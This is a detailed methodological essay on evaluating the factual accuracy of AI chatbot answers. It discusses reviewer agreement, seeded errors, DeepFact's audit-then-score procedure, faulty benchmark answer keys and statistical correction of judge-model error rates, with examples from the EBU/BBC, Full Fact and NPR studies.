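Kappa also depends on how common the flags are. If each reviewer had flagged half of the answers and they had again agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80. Kappas from two reviews are therefore hard to compare when the share of flagged answers differs greatly between the reviews.

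The same arithmetic helps interpret published agreement figures. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company adjusted its judge models until they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. That agreement would give a kappa of 0.67 if the experts and the judges each flagged 30% of the answers, but only 0.22 if they each flagged 10%.

Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two reviewers who both remember last year's tax rate, and don't know it has changed, will both pass an answer that repeats it. Kappa is most useful in a trial run. If it is low, the organiser should read the disagreements, rewrite the instructions and try again with new answers.

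The EBU and BBC gave the journalists written and video briefings and examples of each severity level, but the share of answers with a significant issue still ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster graded its own set of answers, mostly in its own language, so the assistants may have done worse in some languages, or some journalists may have graded more strictly. The EBU and BBC think differences in interpretation probably explain part of the range. They could measure how much by having every broadcaster grade the same 20 or 30 answers in English.

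### Labels and severity

A reviewer who can only choose "right" or "wrong" must treat a misspelt name and an invented law alike. The EBU and BBC therefore gave reviewers the options "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". For accuracy, an issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The cut-off greatly affects the result, because 45% of the answers had a significant issue but 81% had an issue of some kind.

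Merging severity levels makes a result harder to interpret. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) leads with the finding that half of the answers were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. A reader deciding whether to trust a chatbot about medicines would want to know how many were "highly" problematic.

Adding up marks for different qualities can hide errors. Which?, a British consumer organisation, graded answers about personal finance on accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility, with 20 points for each. Under that scheme, an answer with 5 points for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 85 out of 100. An answer should fail if its accuracy mark is below a set minimum, whatever its total score.

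Recording the kind of error the reviewer found also helps, because different kinds need different repairs. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists eight kinds of inaccuracy, including outdated facts, events in the wrong order, false causes and wrong scope. ChatGPT's statement that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe" has the wrong scope, because seven was the figure for the UK alone. A newer source would prevent many of the outdated answers but not this mistake.

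### Settling disagreements

When reviewers disagree about a fact, a majority vote can give the wrong answer. If two reviewers pass a claim about parking fines because they found nothing against it, and a third flags it and supplies the current regulation, the third is probably right, so the evidence should outweigh the vote. Niwa and colleagues' annotators followed a similar rule. Voting makes more sense for questions of judgment, such as whether an omission is serious enough to mislead.

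If the evidence doesn't settle a disagreement, a senior reviewer or subject expert can decide, preferably without knowing who gave which label. The organiser should keep the original labels as well as the final one, because kappa calculated after the discussion would be close to 1 and wouldn't measure how well the reviewers agreed independently. Some claims will stay unresolved, and labelling them "disputed" is more accurate than forcing a verdict.

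In the EBU and BBC exercise, each broadcaster's project team rechecked every "significant" rating to see whether the evidence supported it. They compared similar cases and, where necessary, asked the journalist who had given the rating. This was a good way to remove false alarms, but it could not recover errors that a journalist had overlooked, because answers rated "no issues" didn't get the same second look. Rechecking a random sample of those answers would have tested for overlooked errors too.

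### What a moderator does with a confirmed error

After a reviewer marks a problem in an answer, a moderator decides what to do with the answer. Suppose a city council runs a chatbot whose answers a moderator can hold back before residents see them. If the chatbot says that a new law makes it illegal to buy disposable vapes, as Gemini told the BBC, the moderator can change that one sentence to say that the law bans their sale and supply. The moderator should send an answer about whether a surrogacy agreement is valid to a lawyer, and withhold it from the resident in the meantime. If a death toll is changing by the hour and the sources conflict, the moderator can withhold the number. The moderator can let through an error that would not affect what anyone believes or does, and note it in the record.

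The chatbot writes a new reply each time, so correcting one answer doesn't prevent another resident from getting the same error. Someone has to find the cause, which may be an old page on the council's website, a bad search result or something the model learned in training. To do that, they need the exact question and answer, the date, the model version, the sources it used and the reviewer's evidence. If residents have already seen the error, the council may also need to contact them.

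The council should then add the question, in several wordings, to the test it runs before each update, because a company can fix the answer to one wording and leave the problem in place. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions its search summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary. This protects users who ask exactly those questions, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft's summaries have become better at handling propaganda. A tester can check whether a fix extends to other wordings by keeping some versions of each question private.

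Publishing a correction may help, but testers can't assume that it has worked. Research described by NPR suggests that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in their training text. But Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false online claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

Sometimes the reviewer finds that the model was right and the reference answer was out of date. The organiser then has to correct the reference answer and rescore earlier results. Setting a date to recheck each reference answer about a law, price or officeholder would prevent many of these cases. Adding known failures to a test helps show whether they come back, but the test will then overstate how often the model is wrong on ordinary questions.

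### Why three exercises gave such different pictures

Someone who read only the headline results could conclude that chatbots are wrong nearly half the time, mostly reliable, or better than search engines.

| | EBU and BBC | Full Fact | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 24 May to 10 June 2025 | Daily for ten weeks | Mid-July 2026 |
| Questions | 30 common news questions, plus some local ones | 22, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support | 30, based on 15 false stories |
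| What reviewers judged | Accuracy, sourcing, opinion, editorialising, context | Factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility | Whether the answer rejected the false story |
| Main result | 45% had a significant issue | Accurate on many questions, with recurring errors about dates and UK nations | Chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time |

The EBU and BBC tested the free versions of four assistants. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. These versions are all old by late 2026, so the results no longer describe what users get.

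The 45% also covers more than factual errors. Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, which included answers with no link to a source. About 14% of answers (45 minus 31) had adequate sourcing but a significant issue of another kind. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), reported that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, which is too strong if some of those answers were accurate but lacked a proper link.

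Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing faults. These faults appeared in 72% of its answers and in 18% of the answers from the other three assistants. The wording of the questions may have contributed. Each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles. People who ask about the news without that request might see fewer such faults.

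Full Fact could detect errors that come and go, which a test on a single day often misses. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer one day in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing it. Seven daily tests would miss it 48% of the time if the days were independent, and 70 would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. Daily testing also covers rule changes during the test that make a previously correct answer wrong. Some chatbots presented old information as current, and one stopped giving a coherent answer to a question.

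Several chatbots also gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all four nations. Repeating a question reveals this error only if the chatbot sometimes answers correctly. If it gives England's rule every day without saying that the rule is England's, a reviewer will find the error only by knowing that Scotland's rule is different. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind Full Fact's most sensitive questions.

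NPR asked about each false story twice, once neutrally ("did this happen?") and once as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). Its reviewers checked whether each answer challenged the story at the start, analysed the story or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. They rated an answer a debunk if it did all three, a complete failure if it did none, and "muddled" otherwise. They checked only the central facts, so an answer could reject the false story and still contain a wrong date.

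To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. This rule was lenient toward search engines, because one link to general background was enough for a pass, even if the user would probably have clicked on something else. The chatbots still failed less often, so the result is fairly convincing for stories of this kind. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search results themselves.

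Google objected that such questions are rare. That is a good reason not to treat NPR's figures as a general error rate, but people who encounter a false story do ask about it, and the test measured how chatbots respond when they do.

Differences in definitions alone can give the same answer opposite verdicts. NPR would count an answer that correctly rejects the false story but gives no sources as a debunk, while the EBU and BBC would count it as having a significant sourcing fault. The dates matter too, but we can't tell how much from these exercises. The BBC's share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, but the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones. Comparing 45% in 2025 with NPR's 2026 figures would mix any real improvement with changes in the questions and scoring.

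### When hand grading disagrees with a benchmark

Human review can also distinguish between models with similar automatic scores. For example, two models might tie on a benchmark, but one might score much higher when a research group gives them tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

The gap would measure the quality of the work as well as its factual accuracy, because a report can miss the key findings without containing a false sentence. The tasks would also come from one organisation, so another employer might see a different gap. Still, someone choosing between these models for similar work would learn more from the hand grading than from the benchmark. Replacing the human graders with a judge model could hide some of the gap, since it may favour its own output.

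### What people catch that automatic checks tend to miss

A source check tests the claims in an answer, so it can easily miss an omission. The Belgian broadcaster VRT got an answer from ChatGPT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. But the researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer implies a share of about 11%, when the share among the investigated events was 86%. A checker that searched the source for 25 and 219 would find both numbers, but a person who reads the passage to understand it has a good chance of noticing that only 29 events were investigated.

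Even checking the cited source does not reveal some omissions. Copilot described the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian* without mentioning that a diver had died during the preparations, delaying the work. The reviewer at Rai, the Italian broadcaster, noticed the omission because they knew the story. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with roughly 10% for each of the other assistants, probably because its answers were the shortest.

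Outdated facts can pass a source check because the old source supports them. Canada's CBC received an answer from Copilot that NATO had 30 members and Sweden had not yet joined. The answer accurately cited a CBC article from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. A program could catch this by comparing the article's date with the date of the question and searching for newer sources, but someone has to anticipate the problem and add that step.

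It is harder to write a rule for misleading emphasis. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its warning that it had found no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph. A checker searching for a warning would have found it, but many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

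Nobody ran an automatic checker on these answers, so the number of faults it would have missed is unknown. The EBU and BBC also helped the reviewers by including a separate question on the form about whether each answer gave a non-expert enough context to understand it. Reviewers who only judge whether each claim is true could reasonably pass both of ChatGPT's numbers about the weather.

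## Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

Two reviewers who agree on every claim can still miss errors. Suppose each of them catches 70 of 100 false claims. If their mistakes are independent, they will both catch 49, only one of them will catch another 42, and both will miss 9, so together they find 91. If they miss the same 30, they never disagree, and together they find only 70. The second pair has a higher kappa but misses more than three times as many errors.

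Reviewers can miss the same errors because they used the same website or followed each other's judgement. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, a study of how well people check AI-written research reports, second reviewers from a slightly different field often deferred to the first reviewer. This can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, so an organiser needs claims with known answers to measure how many errors reviewers miss.

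### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that the organiser hides among the items under review. If reviewers flag 35 of 50 seeded errors, their sensitivity to errors of that kind is about 70%.

The easiest way to make a realistic one is to take a true sentence from the material and change one detail. The organiser then only has to confirm that the change made the sentence false, which is much quicker than checking a new claim from scratch. *DeepFact* gives three examples:

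| Kind of mistake | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Credits one finding about resistance genes to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two names |
| Interpreting evidence | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalising | Persistence was among the factors behind language learners' listening scores | Persistence was the primary factor |

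Seeded errors should resemble mistakes that models make. The researchers drew their error types from a pilot study of real reports. For Rosenbaum's book, a useful seeded error would have been a fluent, invented quotation that cited a real book. Seeding dead links would have overstated his editors' ability to catch errors, because dead links are easier to spot.

The organiser should also seed some true claims, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every seeded error. The researchers chose true claims with a clear citation and a narrow scope, such as a single statistic. A model and then a person confirmed that the source supported each one. These claims are easier to confirm than most, so a test that uses them probably underestimates how often reviewers flag true claims.

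The number of seeded errors determines how precise the result is. If reviewers catch 70% of them, their true sensitivity could plausibly lie in these ranges:

| Seeded errors | 95% range for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 63% to 76% |

Dividing 100 seeded errors among four kinds leaves only 25 of each, which is too few to reliably distinguish a 60% catch rate from an 80% one.

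Reviewers may recognise a seeded error if it looks different from the text around it. In two of the three printed examples, the altered sentence lacks the original's link. If the reviewers saw the sentences in that form, the missing link may have been a clue. The altered detail also has to fit the rest of the document, because if the original figure appears again two pages later, a reviewer may spot the contradiction without opening a source.

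It helps to scatter the seeded errors at random, give different reviewers different ones and stop using any that people have discussed. In a live queue, the organiser also needs a way to block seeded errors from publication, or the ones that reviewers miss will reach readers.

The overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors. Suppose reviewers in a test catch 19 of 20 dead links, 14 of 20 wrong dates and 6 of 20 dropped qualifications, such as a missing "in most cases". Their overall rate is 39 out of 60, or 65%. If 10% of real errors are dead links, 30% are wrong dates and 60% are dropped qualifications, the expected catch rate on real errors is about 49%.

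### Experts checking reports in their own fields

*DeepFact*, which appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, tested experts with seeded errors. The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, and each had published research on the subject they checked. Each expert wrote six research questions, which AI systems answered by searching the web and writing long reports. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

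The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring claims that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. They planned for 25% of the items to be hidden known-answer claims, with four false claims for every true one. The final test set had 621 claims, of which 143 were known-answer claims (120 false and 23 true). The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

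Working without help, the experts correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence. Faulty test items don't explain the low score, because the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers when the researchers later revealed the hidden claims.

The experts' 60.8% accuracy covers both true and false claims, so it isn't their sensitivity, the share of errors they caught. An expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the experts judged all 23 true claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 seeded errors, and if they judged none of them correctly, they caught 87. Their sensitivity was therefore between 53% and 73%, so they missed at least a quarter of the errors in their own fields.

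### Audit-then-score

The researchers then used models to find mistakes in the experts' labels, with a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts label the claims on their own and give their reasons.
2. A model checks the same claims.
3. Where the model disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
4. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing label, and keeps or changes the label. In the main experiment, the auditors were the experts themselves.
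5. The researchers score the model against the revised labels.

The researchers did this three times with increasingly strong models. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and then to 90.9% (130 of 143). The researchers conclude that experts are better at auditing an argument than at labelling a claim from scratch.

The experts got better at catching errors. They gave 130 correct answers, of which at most 23 could be for true claims, so they recognised at least 107 of the 120 false claims, or 89%, compared with at most 73% before. Their false alarm rate is much less certain. If they caught all 120 false claims, they wrongly rejected 13 of the 23 true ones, so they could have accepted anywhere from 43% to 100% of the true claims.

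The study also used few experts, apparently five, since the test set has 15 reports and each expert took three. The researchers recalculated the results many times with random selections of the 15 reports. The gain in the last round was 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.9, so it doesn't depend on one or two reports. Other experts might still do better or worse than these.

Another possible objection is that the experts simply gave in to a persuasive machine. The published percentages for the first round convert to these counts:

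| Before the audit | Hidden claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right, model right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert wrong, model wrong | 16 | 0 |

The model led the experts to abandon a correct answer in only 4 of 23 cases and to correct 32 of their 40 mistakes where it was right. They were clearly not accepting every answer it gave. But this was the weakest of the three models, and a stronger one may be more persuasive when it is wrong.

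The last row shows the limit of the procedure, which sends only disagreements to the auditor. If the expert and the model make the same mistake, the auditor won't see it until another model disagrees. The researchers plan to have models audit most later revisions, with periodic checks by experts. Any mistakes the models share will then be harder to find.

The experts may also have improved because they saw the same claims again. The three audit rounds added about half as much expert time as the first round had taken. No comparison group spent that time rechecking claims without a model's evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence and how much from the extra effort.

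### The verifier's score

The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the final labels. It passed 88% of the supported claims and, judging from the published figures, caught roughly three quarters of the unsupported ones.

The newer method had also helped revise those labels by challenging them in the second and third rounds. The older method, SAFE, could not challenge them, so the real gap between the two is probably smaller than the published one. Experts had to approve each change, which limits the newer method's advantage but doesn't remove it.

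DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an outside set of scientific claims. The researchers then reviewed the disagreements and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. They extrapolated part of that increase from ten cases that experts could settle, four of which the experts decided in the model's favour. Reviewing only disagreements can't lower a model's score, because any mistake that the model shares with the original label still counts as correct.

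### Errors in summaries that people had passed

Researchers can also find missed errors by rechecking items that reviewers approved. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked 500 summaries that annotators had labelled as consistent with their source texts. They instructed a language model to suggest too many possible errors rather than too few, then judged each suggestion themselves.

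A recheck of 500 summaries that had originally passed review found errors in 128 and none in 284. The other 88 were apparently dropped because the recheck was inconclusive. At least 26% of the 500 had therefore been wrongly passed, or 31% of the 412 that could be settled. Across a larger set that included summaries already marked as faulty, the number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

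These were errors of faithfulness to the source article, so some of the statements may be true. For example, a summary that added a footballer's first name counted as inconsistent if the article didn't include it. The original annotations were meant to help people revise summaries, so missing a minor error mattered less. The researchers also saw the model's suggestion before they judged it, which may have made them more inclined to find an error. Two annotators independently judged 150 examples and agreed on 88%, but both could have followed the same suggestion.

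Some errors probably remain undetected. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four models on the finished set, the models most often missed true details that the source didn't mention. After the researchers replaced such details with false ones, a model detected 88% of the replacements. A second review that relies on a model's suggestions is therefore likely to miss true but unsupported details.

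### Wrong reference answers

The people who write a benchmark's reference answers miss errors too. In SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, at least two people supplied a source for each question, but some of the answers were still wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified*. They first reduced the 4,326 questions to 1,218, mainly by removing near-duplicates and questions from certain websites or on overrepresented topics. Then they looked for conflicting sources.

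The researchers removed 101 questions because the answer was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers that differed too much, for a total of 12% of the 1,218 questions. This is not the share of wrong answers, since some questions were only ambiguous and the researchers corrected others without removing them. These removals, and a rule that accepted a range for numerical answers, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 with no change to the model.

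The 12% may also be higher than the rate in SimpleQA as a whole. Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all got wrong. This raised the share of faulty questions, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly. A benchmark maker who keeps only the questions the model is marked wrong on will keep 97 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 24%.

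*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of academic questions designed to be so hard that the leading models would fail. Its makers called each solution "unambiguous and easily verifiable". *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse used an AI search agent and independent experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

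In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One of the corrected questions asked how often a model would accept words proposed by an identical copy of itself. The official answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips differ slightly in how they do the arithmetic, but in theory the answer is always.

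The 73% figure overstates how many answers were wrong, because it includes questions where only the worked solution was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score. The scores give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all the text questions. If the gain came only from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the text questions (9.95 ÷ 38.04). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

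Some of these changes only fixed the wording, and the uncertain questions may include more wrong answers, so 26% isn't an exact error rate either. Models also helped find and fix the faults. Experts made the final decisions, but the models' suggestions may have made some revised answers more like typical model outputs.

Both audits covered the original exam. Their error rates don't apply to HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version that has since replaced the original in the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

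Correcting one benchmark doesn't correct others that copied from it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had copied mistakes unchanged from two older ones, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, sometimes into many variants of the same question.

Wrong labels in a test set can also make the worse model look better. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten standard test sets. On the mislabelled items, larger models scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected ones. A slightly higher rate of label errors would have led developers to choose the wrong model.

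### The Nobel Prize dispute

Professional fact-checkers sometimes reject a true claim. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, reviewed Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It objected to the sentence "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony", saying the medicine prize had come first in recent years.

Mike Caulfield, in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, explains that the Nobel Prizes are announced and awarded in different orders. The committees announce the medicine prize first, but the physics prize comes first at the ceremony. Caulfield had put the sentence into a fact-checking prompt he had written for Claude, expecting it to confirm the error. He then checked the programme for the 2024 ceremony and a video of the awards. PolitiFact confirmed with the Nobel Foundation that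 physics traditionally comes first at the ceremony and updated its article.

Caulfield suspects that the fact-checker read "presented" as "announced" and searched for the announcement schedule, but he has no inside knowledge. If he is right, the search would have produced good sources that seemed to confirm the mistake. A second reviewer who misread the sentence in the same way would have agreed. The free version of Google's AI Mode also confused the order of presentation with the order of announcement, while the paid version got the answer right.

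Seeded errors can't reveal when a reviewer misreads a true claim and rejects it, because seeded claims are false. Detecting this mistake requires hidden true claims, some of them easy to misread. As a simple precaution, reviewers can write down the claim's exact wording before searching and compare the evidence with it again before giving a verdict.

Caulfield argues that fact-checkers should use paid AI models to raise questions they hadn't thought of. The model did that here, but one success that he chose to write about is little evidence of how often it would help. He also advises working out how an AI error arose before calling it a hallucination. That is useful even without a paid model, because looking for the cause of this supposed error would probably have revealed the two orders.

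### When errors are rare

About two in five claims in the *DeepFact* test set were unsupported, including both errors inserted on purpose and mistakes already in the reports. A moderator may see only one false claim in a hundred, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. When tools are rare, people get used to answering "no" and give that answer sooner. A reviewer who has just passed 99 correct answers may read the next one quickly for a similar reason. But reading claims is a different task, so the percentages won't carry over exactly.

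Seeding errors can distort the measurement because it makes errors more common. If an organiser adds 100 false claims to 300 claims, three of which are already false, the share of false claims rises from 1% to 26%. Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in their normal work.

Adding one seeded error for every 100 claims changes the rate much less, but placing 100 of them takes 10,000 claims. A moderator who reviews 200 claims a day would need ten working weeks. A sensible compromise is to run a short test with many seeded errors, treat its result as the best case, and keep adding a few to the normal queue throughout the review.

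### When reviewers are tired

*DeepFact* reports that annotators in its pilot concentrated well on the first several claims and did worse as a long session went on, but it doesn't measure the decline. Norman Mackworth measured a similar decline in the 1940s, in research prompted by radar operators who missed signals. Volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

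An organiser can measure fatigue by spreading seeded errors of similar difficulty evenly through the day. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 in the first hour and 28 of 50 in the fourth, shortening the sessions would probably help them catch more errors than improving the instructions would. The items should be in random order, because if the hardest ones come last, their difficulty will be mistaken for fatigue.

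### When a machine gives its verdict first

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw the machine's suggestion with the image, and wrong suggestions often misled them. The *DeepFact* experts gave their own verdict before seeing the model's, and it misled them in only 4 of the 23 cases where they had been right and it was wrong. The tasks were too different to show that judging first explains the difference in results, but the results fit the advice to let reviewers judge before they see the model's answer.

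A team can test its own reviewers with seeded errors that the machine wrongly passes, showing the machine's "pass" to only half of the reviewers. If those who see the verdict catch 45% of the errors and those who don't catch 70%, seeing it makes reviewers miss 25 more errors in every 100. If the test used only errors that the machine flags, seeing the verdict would appear to help, because reviewers who followed it would always be right.

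## Estimating the real error rate from an imperfect check

Suppose a checker flags 250 of 1,000 answers. The real number of wrong answers is probably not 250, because the checker misses some errors and flags some correct answers. Someone who knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity, perhaps from a test with seeded errors, can estimate the real number.

### From flags to errors

Let r be the share of answers that are wrong. The checker flags some of these and, by mistake, some of the correct ones:

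flagged rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the correction:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They correct accuracy instead of the error rate, which swaps the roles of sensitivity and specificity but gives the same result.

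If the checker has a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.82, the true error rate is (0.25 + 0.82 − 1)/(0.78 + 0.82 − 1) = 0.07/0.60, or 11.7%. About 117 of the 1,000 answers are wrong:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 91 | 26 | 117 |
| Correct answers | 159 | 724 | 883 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The checker judges 815 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but it flags more than twice as many answers as are wrong. Agreement with human labels is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the checker's error count is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge model that agrees with people on 85% of answers can still overstate or understate the error rate by up to 15 percentage points.

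### When nearly all the answers are right

This checker wrongly flags 18% of correct answers, so it would flag about 180 of 1,000 even if none were wrong. Close to that level, the estimate depends on a small difference between two large numbers:

| Answers flagged | Estimated errors |
|---|---|
| 300 | 200 |
| 250 | 117 |
| 200 | 33 |
| 180 | 0 |
| 170 | −17 |

A negative estimate can arise by chance, or because the checker's specificity is higher than the figure in the formula. The usual remedy is to report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the study set the estimate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 matched a smaller share of pairs than that. But 3 mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false alarm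 rate from 1% to 9%, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that there were no similar pairs.

Small mistakes in the specificity change the estimate substantially. With 250 flags, the estimate is 117 errors if the specificity is 0.82, 86 if it is 0.80, and 145 if it is 0.84. Measuring a specificity of 0.82 to within two percentage points takes about 1,400 correct answers.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. If the sensitivity in the example was measured on 100 wrong answers and the specificity on 100 correct ones, the interval runs from 0% to about 23%. With 200 wrong and 1,000 correct answers, it narrows to roughly 6% to 17%.

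Lee and colleagues also describe a case in which 200 human-checked answers narrow the interval to less than 10 points. But the estimate in that case is exactly zero, so the formula discards the half of the interval below zero. Their intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average for real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers.

### When the sensitivity comes from easier material

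Suppose the checker's 0.78 detection rate was measured on seeded errors that were easier to spot than the real ones, and the checker catches only half of the real ones. The 250 flags would then imply 219 wrong answers, 109 of them missed. An organiser who trusted the 0.78 would report 117 wrong answers, 26 of them missed.

Sensitivity can vary widely within a single task. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested Pixtral-Large on the text of scientific manuscripts containing known errors. The model detected 67% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, 36% of the numerical contradictions and none of the reversed trends.

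A change in the error rate alone does not make the corrected estimate inaccurate. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues measured a judge on material where between 25% and 75% of the answers were correct, then applied the correction to material where 50% were. The estimate stayed accurate because the judge recognised right answers at the same rate in both sets of material, and wrong answers at the same rate in both.

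A real judge's sensitivity and specificity may change with the model under test, even when the questions stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. When the correction used the same sensitivity and specificity figures for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

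Using separate figures for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. For Gemma, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09, and dividing by it magnifies every error about elevenfold. Fiedler recommends publishing this quantity for each model and making weaker claims when it is low.

### How many answers to check by hand

If people check a random sample of the answers themselves, they can estimate the error rate without the correction. For a sample of n answers with an error rate of p, the 95% interval is approximately:

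p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 36 of 300 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 12%, give or take 3.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, so 1,200 answers would give a margin of about 1.8 points.

This formula fails when errors are very rare. If nobody finds an error in 300 answers, it gives a margin of zero, as if the model never made mistakes. A better method is to find the highest error rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of finding no errors. With a rate of 1%, the chance that 300 random answers are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean checks are consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, and the limit for n clean checks is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks.

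The rule of three assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 70% of errors and find none in 300 checks, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

It also assumes that the items are independent, but claims from the same answer often aren't. Suppose the 300 items are claims from 30 answers, ten from each, and the errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 claims then give about as much information as 107 independent ones, by the same formula that reduced nine similar judges to about two. Spreading the same number of claims over more answers gives a more precise result.

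### Checking some answers more heavily

Most of the answers checked in a random sample are correct. The organiser can instead check more answers from groups where errors are likely, as long as the error rate calculation adjusts for the uneven sampling.

In the 1,000-answer example, suppose people check 100 of the 250 flagged answers and 100 of the 750 passed ones, and find 36 and 4 errors. The raw error rate, 40 in 200, is far too high because flagged answers are overrepresented. Each checked answer from the flagged group stands for 2.5 answers, and each one from the passed group stands for 7.5:

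estimated errors = 36 × 2.5 + 4 × 7.5 = 120

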